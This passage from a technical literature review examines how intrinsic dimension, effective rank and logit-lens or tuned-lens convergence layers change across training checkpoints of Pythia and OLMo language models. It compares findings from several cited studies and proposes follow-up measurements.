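*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) covered more sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at steps 0, 512, 1,000, 10,000 and then roughly every 25,000 steps. The prompts were simple sums and products, plus unfinished sentences about a war that began in a given year, which the model had to complete with a later year. On the arithmetic prompts, models of every size developed a peak in intrinsic dimension in the middle layers during training. On the war prompts, the smaller models developed a peak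 but the larger ones changed little.

These arithmetic prompts are a poor substitute for ordinary text because they differ only in two numbers and an operation. A peak in intrinsic dimension on these prompts may reflect how the model handles numbers, and it need not appear at the same training step as a peak on natural language.

Joshi and colleagues compared four estimators of intrinsic dimension (TwoNN, GRIDE and two versions of an older maximum-likelihood estimator that uses between 12 and 24 neighbours) and found similar trends with all of them. But the comparison covers only MLP outputs in fully trained models, and the same study found that these have sharper humps than the residual stream. It is still unknown whether all four estimators would give the same onset for the peak in the residual stream.

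### Which onset does each study support?

| Study | Pythia models | Text | Onset supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 410M, 1.4B, 6.9B | template sentences, the Pile | a transition at about step 1,000, at all three sizes |
| Cheng and colleagues | 6.9B | novels, Wikipedia, the Pile | the peak sharpens between steps 512 and 143,000; no date for its first appearance |
| Cheng and Antonello | 6.9B | the Pile | the peak emerges and moves after step 1,000; layer 13 is its final position |
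| Joshi and colleagues | 14M to 6.9B | arithmetic and year prompts | a hump forms after step 0, with no checkpoints between 1,000 and 10,000 |

When the peak appears depends partly on how a peak is defined. Any profile that isn't perfectly flat has a highest layer, but if the dimension were 15 in early layers, 18 in the middle and 16 near the end, few people would call that the characteristic peak. One could require the middle-layer maximum to be, say, at least 1.5 times the dimension at both ends. Because the profile keeps sharpening during training, a low threshold might put the onset close to step 1,000, while a high one could put it thousands of steps later.

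Results from an 8-billion-parameter model outside both families suggest that the peak can appear early in training. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applied TwoNN to this model at steps 2,000, 4,000, 10,000, 16,000 and 20,000, and the dimension peaked in the middle-to-deep layers at all five. This is consistent with an onset near step 1,000 in Pythia, but step counts are not comparable between models with different batch sizes.

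### No trace through OLMo's checkpoints

The published nearest-neighbour estimates for OLMo seem to cover only finished models. Li and colleagues followed OLMo 2 through training, but they used measures based on covariance eigenvalues.

The closest substitute is *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026), which counts the linear directions needed to reconstruct activations inside the MLPs. Differences in this count between layers grew early in training in both Pythia and OLMo 2. They then shrank by 60% from their maximum in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and by 53% in the 7-billion one, but ended within 10% of their maximum in every Pythia model. This is only weak evidence that OLMo's profile over depth might flatten late in training, because the activations Kim measured in OLMo-2-7B did not have a middle-heavy profile. Their profile also did not closely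 match that of the MLP's output, which is what enters the residual stream.

The missing measurement would not take long. Cheng and colleagues needed a few hours to extract the vectors for each model and text collection, and about half an hour to estimate the dimensions. The early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 would be a good place to look for the onset. In the first-generation OLMo-7B, it would be more interesting to check whether the late peak appeared together with the middle one. If it appeared much later, it would make little sense to report a single onset for that model.

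### Do extreme coordinates distort the distances?

All these estimators use Euclidean distance. An extreme value that is the same in every vector doesn't affect this distance, because it cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. This largely rules out massive activations as a source of error in the four Pythia studies, because these activations are nearly constant from text to text and usually occur at the first token, while the studies use the last.

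Outlier dimensions are more of a concern, since their values vary with context. If 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 64, that one contributes as much to the average squared distance as all the others together.

Stretching one coordinate can change the dimension estimated from 10,000 points. It would not with unlimited data, because each point would have neighbours that were close in every direction. If 10,000 points were scattered over a strip one kilometre long and one millimetre wide, neighbours would typically be centimetres apart, so the width would hardly affect the distances between them. TwoNN would then estimate a dimension of about one, even though the strip is two-dimensional. A few coordinates with very large variation would likewise tend to lower the estimate.

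Variance in Pythia appears to be concentrated in this way. Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio, an eigenvalue measure that drops when a few directions dominate. It was lower than the TwoNN estimate, although a linear dimension should never be smaller than an intrinsic one. In Cheng and Antonello's results for the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, the participation ratio had a correlation of −0.05 with brain prediction, compared with 0.90 for GRIDE. So GRIDE does not simply track how concentrated the variance is, but its estimates could still be somewhat too low in the layers where a few directions dominate.

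This distortion is unlikely to explain the transition at step 1,000, because outlier dimensions become numerous only later, at least in the last layer of Pythia-12B. It could affect the later sharpening of the peak. Most of those dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so they would lower the estimate mainly at the end of the network and make the middle layers look higher by comparison. One could check this by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before measuring distances at every checkpoint. None of the four Pythia studies appears to have done so.

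## Does effective rank follow the same course?

Effective rank and intrinsic dimension both fall early in training and then rise, but later they seem to diverge. In most of the Pythia models studied, effective rank falls again before training ends, while intrinsic dimension keeps rising. Both results can be true of the same vectors, because a few directions with very large variance lower the effective rank but barely change the local dimension. However, nobody appears to have compared the two on the same vectors late in training, so differences in texts and layers may explain part of the disagreement.

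### Three measures from one set of eigenvalues

To compute effective rank, researchers collect vectors from many texts, subtract the average vector and form the covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue σ_i of this matrix is the variance along one of *d* perpendicular directions, and p_i = σ_i/Σσ_j is that direction's share of the total. If *k* directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is *k*. When the shares are unequal, the effective rank depends on which measure is used.

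*RankMe* is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The *participation ratio* uses their squares:

PR = (Σ σ_i)² / Σ σ_i² = 1 / Σ p_i²

*αReQ* describes how fast the eigenvalues shrink when sorted from largest to smallest, on the assumption that they follow a power law:

σ_i ∝ i^(−αReQ)

The tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the largest when αReQ is 1 and a hundredth when αReQ is 2, so a high αReQ goes with a low effective rank.

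If three directions have variance shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln 4, or about 1.04, so RankMe is about 2.83. The squared shares add up to 0.375, so the participation ratio is about 2.67. A straight line fitted to the logarithms gives an αReQ of about 0.67, although three points are too few to establish a power law.

The participation ratio is never higher than RankMe, and it can be far lower, because squaring the variance shares gives the largest ones more weight. If one direction has half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally, RankMe is about 63 but the participation ratio is only 4.

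### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues studied Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. They ran 15,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text, through each checkpoint. In both families, RankMe collapsed while the learning rate was ramping up, grew two- to threefold, then fell again. αReQ moved the opposite way. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout, so it doesn't show these reversals.

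The team calls the phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". During the compression, variance becomes concentrated in directions that already dominate, while other directions contract.

The main curves come from the last layer, but intermediate layers went through the same sequence of phases. Li and colleagues also found these phases when they changed the number, length or source of the passages. They had only one training run per model, though, so their error bars show variation across texts, not random seeds. The PolyPythias reruns could be used to test whether the phases hold across seeds in the smaller models.

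Sampling error affects the absolute values. With 15,000 vectors of 5,120 coordinates, as in Pythia-12B, the measured participation ratio would be about 3,800 instead of 5,120 even if the vectors were spread equally in all directions. The smallest eigenvalues are even harder to estimate. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* recommends at least 100 vectors per coordinate for a stable estimate of the smallest eigenvalue, and here there are about three per coordinate. This matters most for αReQ if the fitted line includes the small eigenvalues. But the sample size is the same at every checkpoint, so sampling error is unlikely to have produced the rise and fall.

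### When does each phase begin?

Li and colleagues plot the phases but do not state the step at which each begins. The p-values they report for a related set of correlations imply about 20 checkpoints per Pythia model, so the boundaries would be imprecise even if they were stated.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) gives more exact timings for Pythia, based on the models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. RankMe collapsed within the first 128 steps and then partly recovered. On text from the Pile, RankMe in the 2.8-billion-parameter model fell 7%, from 520 at step 100,000 to 484 at step 143,000. The decline could have begun well before step 100,000.

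Li and colleagues place one early OLMo 2 checkpoint, the 7-billion-parameter model at step 1,000, in the collapse phase. Its output was highly repetitive. One continuation began "The sky was a dark" and then repeated "dark" until it ended.

| Phase | Pythia | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | steps 0 to 128, up to 0.27 billion tokens (Billa) | includes step 1,000, about 4.2 billion tokens (Li and colleagues) |
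| Expansion | begins after about step 128 (Billa) | begins after step 1,000 |
| Compression | under way between steps 100,000 and 143,000 in the 2.8-billion model, or 210 to 300 billion tokens (Billa) | no stated date; possibly more than one |

These timings suggest that the end of learning-rate warm-up does not trigger the expansion in Pythia. Warm-up lasts about 1,430 steps, so at step 128 the learning rate was only about 9% of its peak. The collapse happens during warm-up, as Li and colleagues report, but it seems to end long before warm-up does.

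However, the table mixes two versions of RankMe. Billa computes the shares from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more even and raises the result. In the example with one dominant direction and 1,000 small ones, this version gives about 930 instead of 63. Billa also uses different texts, including short sets of test questions. So the two studies' values are not comparable, and their low points may fall at different steps.

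*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that the released Pythia-2.8B checkpoints labelled as steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 load identical weights. A curve through all three would contain at least two false points. Billa used the models trained on deduplicated text, which may not have the same error, but anyone repeating these measurements should first check that the weights differ.

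Studies also disagree somewhat over whether every Pythia model reaches the compression phase. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) uses an information-theoretic measure and finds that the 1.4-billion-parameter model compresses its representations late in training, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model is still expanding them. It suggests that the larger model is undertrained, since Pythia was trained on only about 7% as much data as OLMo 2. Yet in Li and colleagues' results, the 6.9-billion-parameter model has the strongest negative correlation (−0.89) between RankMe and accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions. Accuracy rose during training, so RankMe must have mostly fallen over the checkpoints used. The two studies probably measure different things, so compression by one measure need not imply compression by the other.

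OLMo 2 trained for much longer, and three phases may not be enough to describe its training. Li and colleagues note that the 7-billion-parameter model may go through further expansions and compressions late in training. In the 1-billion-parameter model, RankMe correlates negatively with SciQ accuracy over training (−0.62), but in a separate experiment the team found that RankMe rose with more pretraining. These results could both be true if the separate experiment covered a later expansion.

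### Short phrases first, factual questions later

Li and colleagues also asked what the models learn in each phase. They compared the probabilities from five Pythia models (1 to 12 billion parameters) with those from an *∞-gram model*, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions and answers, 72% of these stretches were at most four tokens long, so agreement with the ∞-gram model mostly measures how well a language model has learned the statistics of short phrases.

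The agreement rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, where the model chooses between four answers, improved in both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, rose suddenly at about the time the agreement levelled off, and most of the gain came during the compression. Li and colleagues conclude that the model stores short phrases during the expansion and that the compression helps it use longer contexts.

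The only evidence for this link is timing, as the paper acknowledges. Any ability that appears late in training will coincide with the compression, whether or not the two are connected. One could test the link by changing the geometry during training, for example with a penalty that keeps RankMe from falling, and checking whether TriviaQA accuracy still rises.

Billa asked a narrower question, whether changes in geometry come before changes in ability. In small transformers trained on tasks such as addition and sorting, RankMe reached its low point before the model learned each of the hard tasks. The models learned the easy tasks while RankMe was still falling, so those tasks showed no gap between the low point and learning. In Pythia-2.8B, only a logical deduction task showed a gap, of about 49,000 steps. That task had just 26 prompts, and accuracy had reached only 50% by the end of training,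 so this is weak evidence that RankMe could forecast new abilities in language models.

### A toy model that expands and then compresses

To find out what might cause the phases, Li and colleagues studied a model simple enough to analyse. It multiplies an input *x* by a matrix θ to get a feature vector, then multiplies that by a matrix W to get a score for each class. The classes stand in for next tokens. Training uses gradient descent on cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

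Let s_i be the *i*-th singular value of the matrix of feature vectors, so that s_i² is proportional to the variance along direction *i*. If the features and W start out suitably balanced, then

ds_i/dt = η g_i s_i

Here η is the learning rate, and g_i measures how strongly the current prediction errors push the features along direction *i*. Large directions therefore grow faster in absolute terms than small ones. Early in training, the errors on frequent classes dominate, so the model learns those classes first.

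In simulations, the features and weights for frequent classes first line up and separate. The feature space then expands as the model grows more confident about these classes, and RankMe rises. Later, the rare classes begin to separate. There are fewer feature dimensions than classes, so the model has to reuse existing directions for the rare ones, mostly the dominant direction. The largest eigenvalue then outgrows the second, and RankMe falls.

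The equation produces this fall in RankMe only if the remaining errors make g_i larger for the dominant direction than for the others, as they do in the simulations. If g_i were the same for every direction, all the s_i would grow by the same factor and the variance shares would not change.

RankMe kept rising when every class was equally frequent, or when there were about as many feature dimensions as classes. The compression therefore required both uneven class frequencies and fewer dimensions than classes. It also disappeared when squared error replaced cross-entropy. Language models meet both conditions, since word frequencies are very uneven and Pythia has about 50,000 tokens but at most 5,120 dimensions. Comparing released models therefore cannot show whether the conditions matter in practice.

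The toy model fits the finding that Pythia-12B overuses words such as "the" and "of" at about step 500. But it has no attention or layers, and it assumes that learning one example does not affect the output for another. It also explains the expansion and compression better than it explains the initial collapse.

### Tokens within a single text

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in Pythia-410M from step 1 to step 143,000. Their *prompt entropy* is the same entropy as in RankMe, but computed from the vectors of all the tokens in one text. Prompt entropy fell steadily in the middle layers, which changed the most during training. The earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase. They see this as support for the idea that early layers mainly convert tokens into a basic representation and then stay much the same.

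A steady decrease is compatible with the expansion that Li and colleagues found, because the tokens within each text can become more alike while the last tokens of different texts become more varied.

The middle-layer decrease may also have a simpler cause, the massive activations that usually occur at the first token. Skean and colleagues' definition of prompt entropy does not exclude that token or subtract the average vector. Suppose one token in a text of 2,048 tokens has a vector 310 times as long as the others, as in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. That token accounts for 98% of the summed squared lengths. Even if all 2,048 vectors were at right angles to one another, the exponential of the prompt entropy would be only about 1.3, compared with 2,048 if they were equally long.

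Two other findings suggest the same thing. Skean and colleagues report that the entropy drops sharply once a layer's output joins the residual stream, while the outputs of attention and the MLP show only mild compression. Song and colleagues removed tokens with extreme norms, subtracted each document's average, and found no such dip in eight trained models. Their participation ratio within a document rose slightly over the first layers and then gradually declined, to a typical value of about 117. These were mostly other models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Recomputing prompt entropy for Pythia-410M without the first token would settle the question.

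### How effective rank can fall while intrinsic dimension rises

Intrinsic dimension and RankMe both fall and recover early in training, although RankMe's low point may come earlier. Later in Pythia-6.9B's training, intrinsic dimension kept rising, while RankMe appears to have mostly fallen.

This is possible because effective rank is a global, linear measure, so a few directions with very high variance can dominate it. Intrinsic dimension is a local measure, and close neighbours can differ in many directions even if most of those directions have little variance.

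For example, suppose the vectors at one checkpoint vary independently along ten directions, each with a variance of 1. RankMe and the true intrinsic dimension are both ten. At a later checkpoint they vary along twenty directions, two with a variance of 100 and eighteen with a variance of 1. The intrinsic dimension has risen to twenty, but RankMe has fallen to 3.2 and the participation ratio to 2.4. An estimate of the intrinsic dimension from 10,000 points would be below twenty but would probably still rise.

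Curvature can instead make RankMe larger than the intrinsic dimension. The points (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t) lie on a single closed curve, so their intrinsic dimension is one, but their variance is equal in 100 directions, so RankMe is 100.

Dominant directions may matter less to the model than their variance suggests. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from Pythia-1B, its SciQ accuracy hardly changed (83.8% to 84.9%). When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A fall in RankMe therefore doesn't mean the model has stopped using its other directions.

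In the last layer, outlier dimensions could explain part of the late fall in effective rank, since Pythia-12B had more of them at the end of training than at step 64,000. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because effective rank also falls in intermediate layers, where most of these dimensions are not outliers.

### A test on the same vectors

It is unclear from the published comparison whether the conflict is real. Li and colleagues used the last tokens of web passages, mostly at the last layer, while the intrinsic-dimension results for Pythia-6.9B come from 20-token sequences at every layer. Computing RankMe, the participation ratio and GRIDE from the same vectors would remove these differences. Pythia-6.9B at steps 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 would be a good choice, because those checkpoints already have intrinsic-dimension estimates. The vectors should come from the middle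 layers as well as the last, and from before the final normalisation.

If RankMe and GRIDE rose and fell together when measured on the same texts and layers, the published conflict would be an artefact of using different ones. If they still diverged, one could remove the ten highest-variance directions at each checkpoint and measure again. If RankMe then stopped falling while GRIDE barely changed, those directions would be the cause of the divergence.

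To test where the growth in intrinsic dimension comes from, one could draw random vectors for each checkpoint from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real vectors. The random vectors would have nearly the same RankMe but no curved structure. If GRIDE rose over training for them too, the growth would come from variance spreading among the many low-variance directions. If it rose only for the real vectors, the model would be developing structure that no measure based on covariance can detect.

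## When do predictions start to settle before the last layer?

Nobody appears to have published the convergence layer for a series of Pythia or OLMo checkpoints, so we don't know when in training this regularity appears. Indirect evidence suggests that as training proceeds, Pythia's predictions become more accurate and settle at later layers. There is less evidence for OLMo, and it is mixed.

### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

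Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, one can write a model's final scores in terms of the vector h_l that leaves any block *l*:

scores = Norm(h_l + F_(l+1) + … + F_L) W

Here F_(l+1) to F_L are what the remaining blocks add, Norm is the final normalisation and W is the output matrix. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out everything the remaining blocks would add:

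LogitLens(h_l) = Norm(h_l) W

The logit lens needs no training, but it works well only if intermediate layers represent words the same way as the last layer, and often they don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some words. Its average prediction over many texts differed from the last layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the average final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

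There are two likely causes. Later blocks may add nearly the same vector whatever the text is, and the logit lens leaves this vector out. The directions that carry information also drift from layer to layer. In Pythia-12B, for example, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the variance.

The *tuned lens* corrects for both:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l stands in for the constant part, and the matrix A_l converts layer *l*'s directions into those of the last layer. With the model's own weights frozen, training adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final prediction p and the lens's prediction q:

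KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction rather than the correct word, so training puts little pressure on it to learn information that the model lacks. In the fully trained Pythia models, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth.

### The convergence layer in an example

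Suppose a model with six layers reads "The cat sat on the". The table gives made-up top words for each layer at two checkpoints.

| Layer | Very early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the |
| 2 | the | floor |
| 3 | the | mat |
| 4 | the | floor |
| 5 | the | mat |
| 6 | the | mat |

At the late checkpoint, the final prediction is "mat". It first ranks top at layer 3, but "floor" replaces it at layer 4. "Mat" stays top from layer 5 onward, so the convergence layer is 5, or 5/6 (0.83) of the depth. Some studies number the layers from 0 and divide by the highest number, which gives 4/5, or 0.80.

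*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) used this second convention to measure six recent models, including Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and found that tokens settled late in most of them. The study suggests that the probabilities first concentrate on fewer words, then the top word becomes fixed, and then the runners-up do. But these results come from the logit lens, which reads intermediate layers poorly, and this may explain some of the lateness.

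### Why an untrained model can look settled

The convergence layer is 1 at the very early checkpoint in the table and much later at the end of training. At the early checkpoint, though, the model has settled on a wrong word that it would give for almost any text.

Two layers that favour the same few words will often agree by chance. This can happen in Pythia-12B, which Macocco and colleagues found overuses a few very common words at about step 500. If each layer predicts "the" 90% of the time and "of" otherwise, they agree on 82% of passages even if their choices are unrelated. A standard correction divides the agreement above chance by the most that agreement could exceed chance. If the layers actually agree on 84% of passages, the corrected score is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

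The tuned lens is more prone to this problem than the logit lens. Even if A_l were zero, so that the lens ignored the text, b_l could still produce a fixed preference for common words. If a checkpoint's final predictions hardly depend on the text, a tuned lens can match them from the first layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that, in trained models, common tokens dominate the early layers' top predictions under the tuned lens but are a minority under the logit lens. Common words will therefore tend to have a lower convergence layer under the tuned lens.

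Measures based on whole distributions are also affected by the model's confidence, which increases during training. Suppose an intermediate layer gives two words equal probability. The KL divergence is 0.02 if the last layer gives them 60% and 40%, but 0.49 if it gives them 95% and 5%. With a threshold of 0.1, the same intermediate prediction would count as converged only in the first case. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions and found that the instruction-tuned models stay further from their own final predictions until later layers, even when the final predictions of the two versions are matched to control for confidence. A comparison between checkpoints needs a similar control.

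A fair test would therefore train a separate tuned lens for each checkpoint and report both how accurate each layer's predictions are and how often they agree with the last layer's. Agreement alone can mislead because the last layer also changes during training. A middle layer of the finished model might predict text better than the last layer of an early checkpoint, yet count as less settled because the finished model's last layer is better still.

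Using the finished model's lens for every checkpoint would take less compute, but its corrections might not fit the directions that an early checkpoint uses. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on LLaMA-13B worked almost as well on Vicuna-13B, a version fine-tuned for chat, so checkpoints close together late in training might also be able to share a lens.

### The output matrix is learning too

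Even a separate lens for each checkpoint leaves one source of confusion. The score of a word is the product of a residual-stream vector h and that word's row w in the output matrix. Between two checkpoints, it changes by

Δscore = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

A prediction can therefore change because the vector changed, the output matrix changed, or both did. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by applying the output matrix from one checkpoint to vectors from another. They used last-layer vectors, but the logit lens applies the same matrix at every layer, so intermediate predictions can change for the same reasons.

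In one example, the input to Pythia-1B at step 1,000 is "The keys to the cabinet". The model's own output matrix gives "is" a higher score than "are", but the finished model's matrix, applied to the same vector, gives "are" the higher score.

To find when the output matrix changes most, the team described each token's row at 32 checkpoints as a sum of a few directions shared between tokens. They combined six measures of change, such as how far these directions rotate, into one score. To see how often the six measures would peak together by chance, they randomly shifted each one in time.

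| Model | Steps with the most change | Tokens | Share of main pretraining | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and 1B | 512 to 1,600 | 1.1 to 3.4 billion | 0.4% to 1.1% | 0.005 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 512 to 1,600 | 1.1 to 3.4 billion | 0.4% to 1.1% | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9,000 to 28,000 | 38 to 117 billion | 1% to 3% | 0.12 |

Pythia has no checkpoint at step 1,600, so the end of its window is an estimate between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The start is also somewhat uncertain, because simpler measures of how far the matrix moves put the largest change just before the window, between checkpoints up to step 512. Still, 20 of the 21 descriptions fitted to Pythia models gave the same window.

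The OLMo-2-7B result could easily be due to chance. Most of the directions in its output matrix emerge late, and their total size grows through most of training. If OLMo 2 also had a short reorganisation in its first thousand steps, the released checkpoints would probably not show it.

Pythia's output matrix also becomes more organised by meaning at this time. WordNet, a lexical database, sorts words into broad categories such as animals. He et al. tested whether a simple classifier could recognise 35 of these categories from individual tokens' rows in the matrix. In Pythia-160M, median accuracy rose from 50% at step 0, no better than guessing, to 87% at the end of training. By step 1,000, the classifier could recognise all 35 categories to some extent.

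The vectors can contain information before the output matrix uses it. By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a classifier trained on last-layer vectors could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between verb forms was still at chance. Using the output matrix from another intermediate checkpoint didn't help, so the output matrix learning slowly doesn't fully explain the gap. The vectors held the information in directions that none of those matrices used.

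For ordinary text, a matrix from later in training did help. The matrix from step 1,000 lowered Pythia-1B's prediction loss by 1.50 nats on vectors from step 256, but by only 0.15 nats on vectors from step 512.

One can't simply use the finished model's matrix for every checkpoint. On Pythia-1B's vectors from step 1,000, that matrix raised accuracy on verb agreement from 80.0% to 92.5%. But when the team first rotated it to align as closely as possible with the step-1,000 matrix, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The apparent gain therefore depends on how the two matrices are oriented relative to each other.

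The timing can also shift without much effect on the final model. He et al. trained models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, changing only the learning rate of the output matrix. Each fourfold increase halved the number of steps the typical direction in the matrix took to reach its peak size, from 128 to 64 to 32. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. In such models, a logit-lens curve could change early in training just because the output matrix learned faster.

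For Pythia, changes in the convergence layer before about step 2,000 would therefore be hard to interpret. Later comparisons are safer because by then the best output matrix for reading a checkpoint's vectors is its own or a neighbouring checkpoint's.

### Rare words settle later in the finished models

The most detailed measurements of convergence in Pythia come from finished models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on a copying task. Each input contained five random words, a target word, ten other random words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. The words in each input had similar frequencies in Pythia's training data, and the frequency groups had matching word lengths.

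In every model, predictions converged later for the rarest of the four groups than for the most common. The table gives the difference as a fraction of the model's depth.

| Model | Layers | Convergence depth across the groups | Delay for rare words, logit lens | Delay for rare words, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
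| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 0.68 to 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.61 to 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The delay in Pythia-1.4B is five to seven layers. It remains under the tuned lens, so misalignment between layers can't explain all of it. These lenses may have been less accurate on the copying task because the team trained them on random tokens. Differences in the length of the words' embedding vectors didn't explain the delay.

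Rare words were not simply harder to copy, since the four larger models chose the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every group. Pythia-70M was right only 30% to 67% of the time, so its convergence layer often marks where it settled on a wrong answer. Random word lists are unlike ordinary text, so the depths in the table may not apply to normal prediction.

Belrose and colleagues found that examples a model needs many training steps to learn also tend to be the ones it classifies in later layers. This is a reason to expect the average convergence layer to rise during training. An early checkpoint mostly predicts common words, while a later one also predicts rarer words, which settle in later layers.

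A checkpoint study should report common and rare words separately, because the average settling layer can rise even when common words settle earlier. Suppose a 24-layer model starts by predicting only common words, which settle at layer 12. Later, 60% of its predictions are common words that settle at layer 10, and 40% are rare words that settle at layer 20. The average has then risen from layer 12 to layer 14.

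### Pythia's intermediate layers become less like the last

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, asked whether a model could save time by stopping at an intermediate layer. They compared each layer with the last by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

S_l = (h_l · h_L) / (|h_l| |h_L|)

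One can apply the same formula to the scores that the output matrix gives at the two layers. In Pythia-12B, early in pretraining, similarity to the last layer rose roughly in a straight line with depth. As training went on, the curve dipped, and by step 143,000 similarity was low and nearly flat across the middle layers. Wei and colleagues conclude that stopping before the last layer becomes less reliable because the last layers determine more of the prediction.

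This is the most direct evidence that Pythia's predictions settle later, but cosine similarity can change when predictions don't. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give the same probabilities as scores of 11, 10 and 9, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Yet the cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.08. The average row of Pythia's output matrix grows during training, which adds an equal amount to every word's score. This amount can differ between layers, and the formula doesn't remove it.

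Most of the outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B's last layer are not outliers in earlier layers, which could lower the similarity between the vectors themselves. For example, if all 5,120 coordinates equal 1 in a middle layer, and the last layer is identical except that 36 of them equal 10, the similarity is only 0.82.

In other models, Wei and colleagues found that the similarity between a layer's scores and the final scores did not always match the overlap in their top predictions. In gpt-oss-20B, the scores stayed similar to the final ones at every layer while the ten most likely tokens kept changing. In Qwen2-7B, the similarity was low or negative for most layers even as the top ten tokens came to overlap.

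Their stopping tests on six finished models avoid this problem because they measure answer accuracy. The rule for when to stop even used the final layer's scores, which a real system wouldn't know in advance. With an accuracy loss of about five percentage points at most, the models could skip no more than 7.3% of their layers on average, and four of the six could skip less than 1%. But these tests used each model's own output matrix without a tuned lens and did not include Pythia.

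A second measure also shows Pythia's layers becoming less alike during training. Gahtan and colleagues combined the similarities between all pairs of layers into an "effective depth", which is 1 if every layer holds the same information up to rotation and scale. Because each layer keeps what earlier layers added, even unrelated updates give a value below 2. With unrelated updates, the 24 layers of Pythia-1.4B would have an effective depth of 1.92. The model was 44% below this value after 2 billion tokens and 26% below it after 300 billion, so its effective depth rose from about 1.08 to 1.42.

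The OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters were already 40% to 41% below the reference at their earliest trained checkpoints in the study, and they stayed close to that through 5 trillion tokens. The growing difference between layers may therefore be specific to Pythia. But effective depth is only loosely related to the convergence layer. It ignores rotations, which can change every prediction, and Gahtan and colleagues averaged the vectors over whole passages rather than using single tokens.

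### Layers come to depend on one another

If later layers merely refined what earlier ones had done, one would expect predictions to settle early. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much a layer's output depends on the layers before it. Let g_i(h) be what layer *i* adds to a vector h. For two layers, with *i* before *j*, the dependence is

δ_ij(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

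Kim and Lim measure how layer *i*, acting first, changes what layer *j* adds. They divide the length of that change by the length of what layer *j* adds when layer *i* is present. If layer *j* adds 3 without layer *i* and 5 with it, the result is 2/5, or 0.4. For larger groups of neighbouring layers, they run every subset of the group and subtract whatever the smaller subsets explain, which leaves the part of the computation that needs all the layers in the group.

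| Model and checkpoint | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, step 0 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1.4B, last measured | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| Pythia-1B, step 0 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| OLMo-1B, 4 billion tokens | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-1B, last measured | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1.08 |

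(Values can exceed 1 because the calculation combines outputs from several subsets.)

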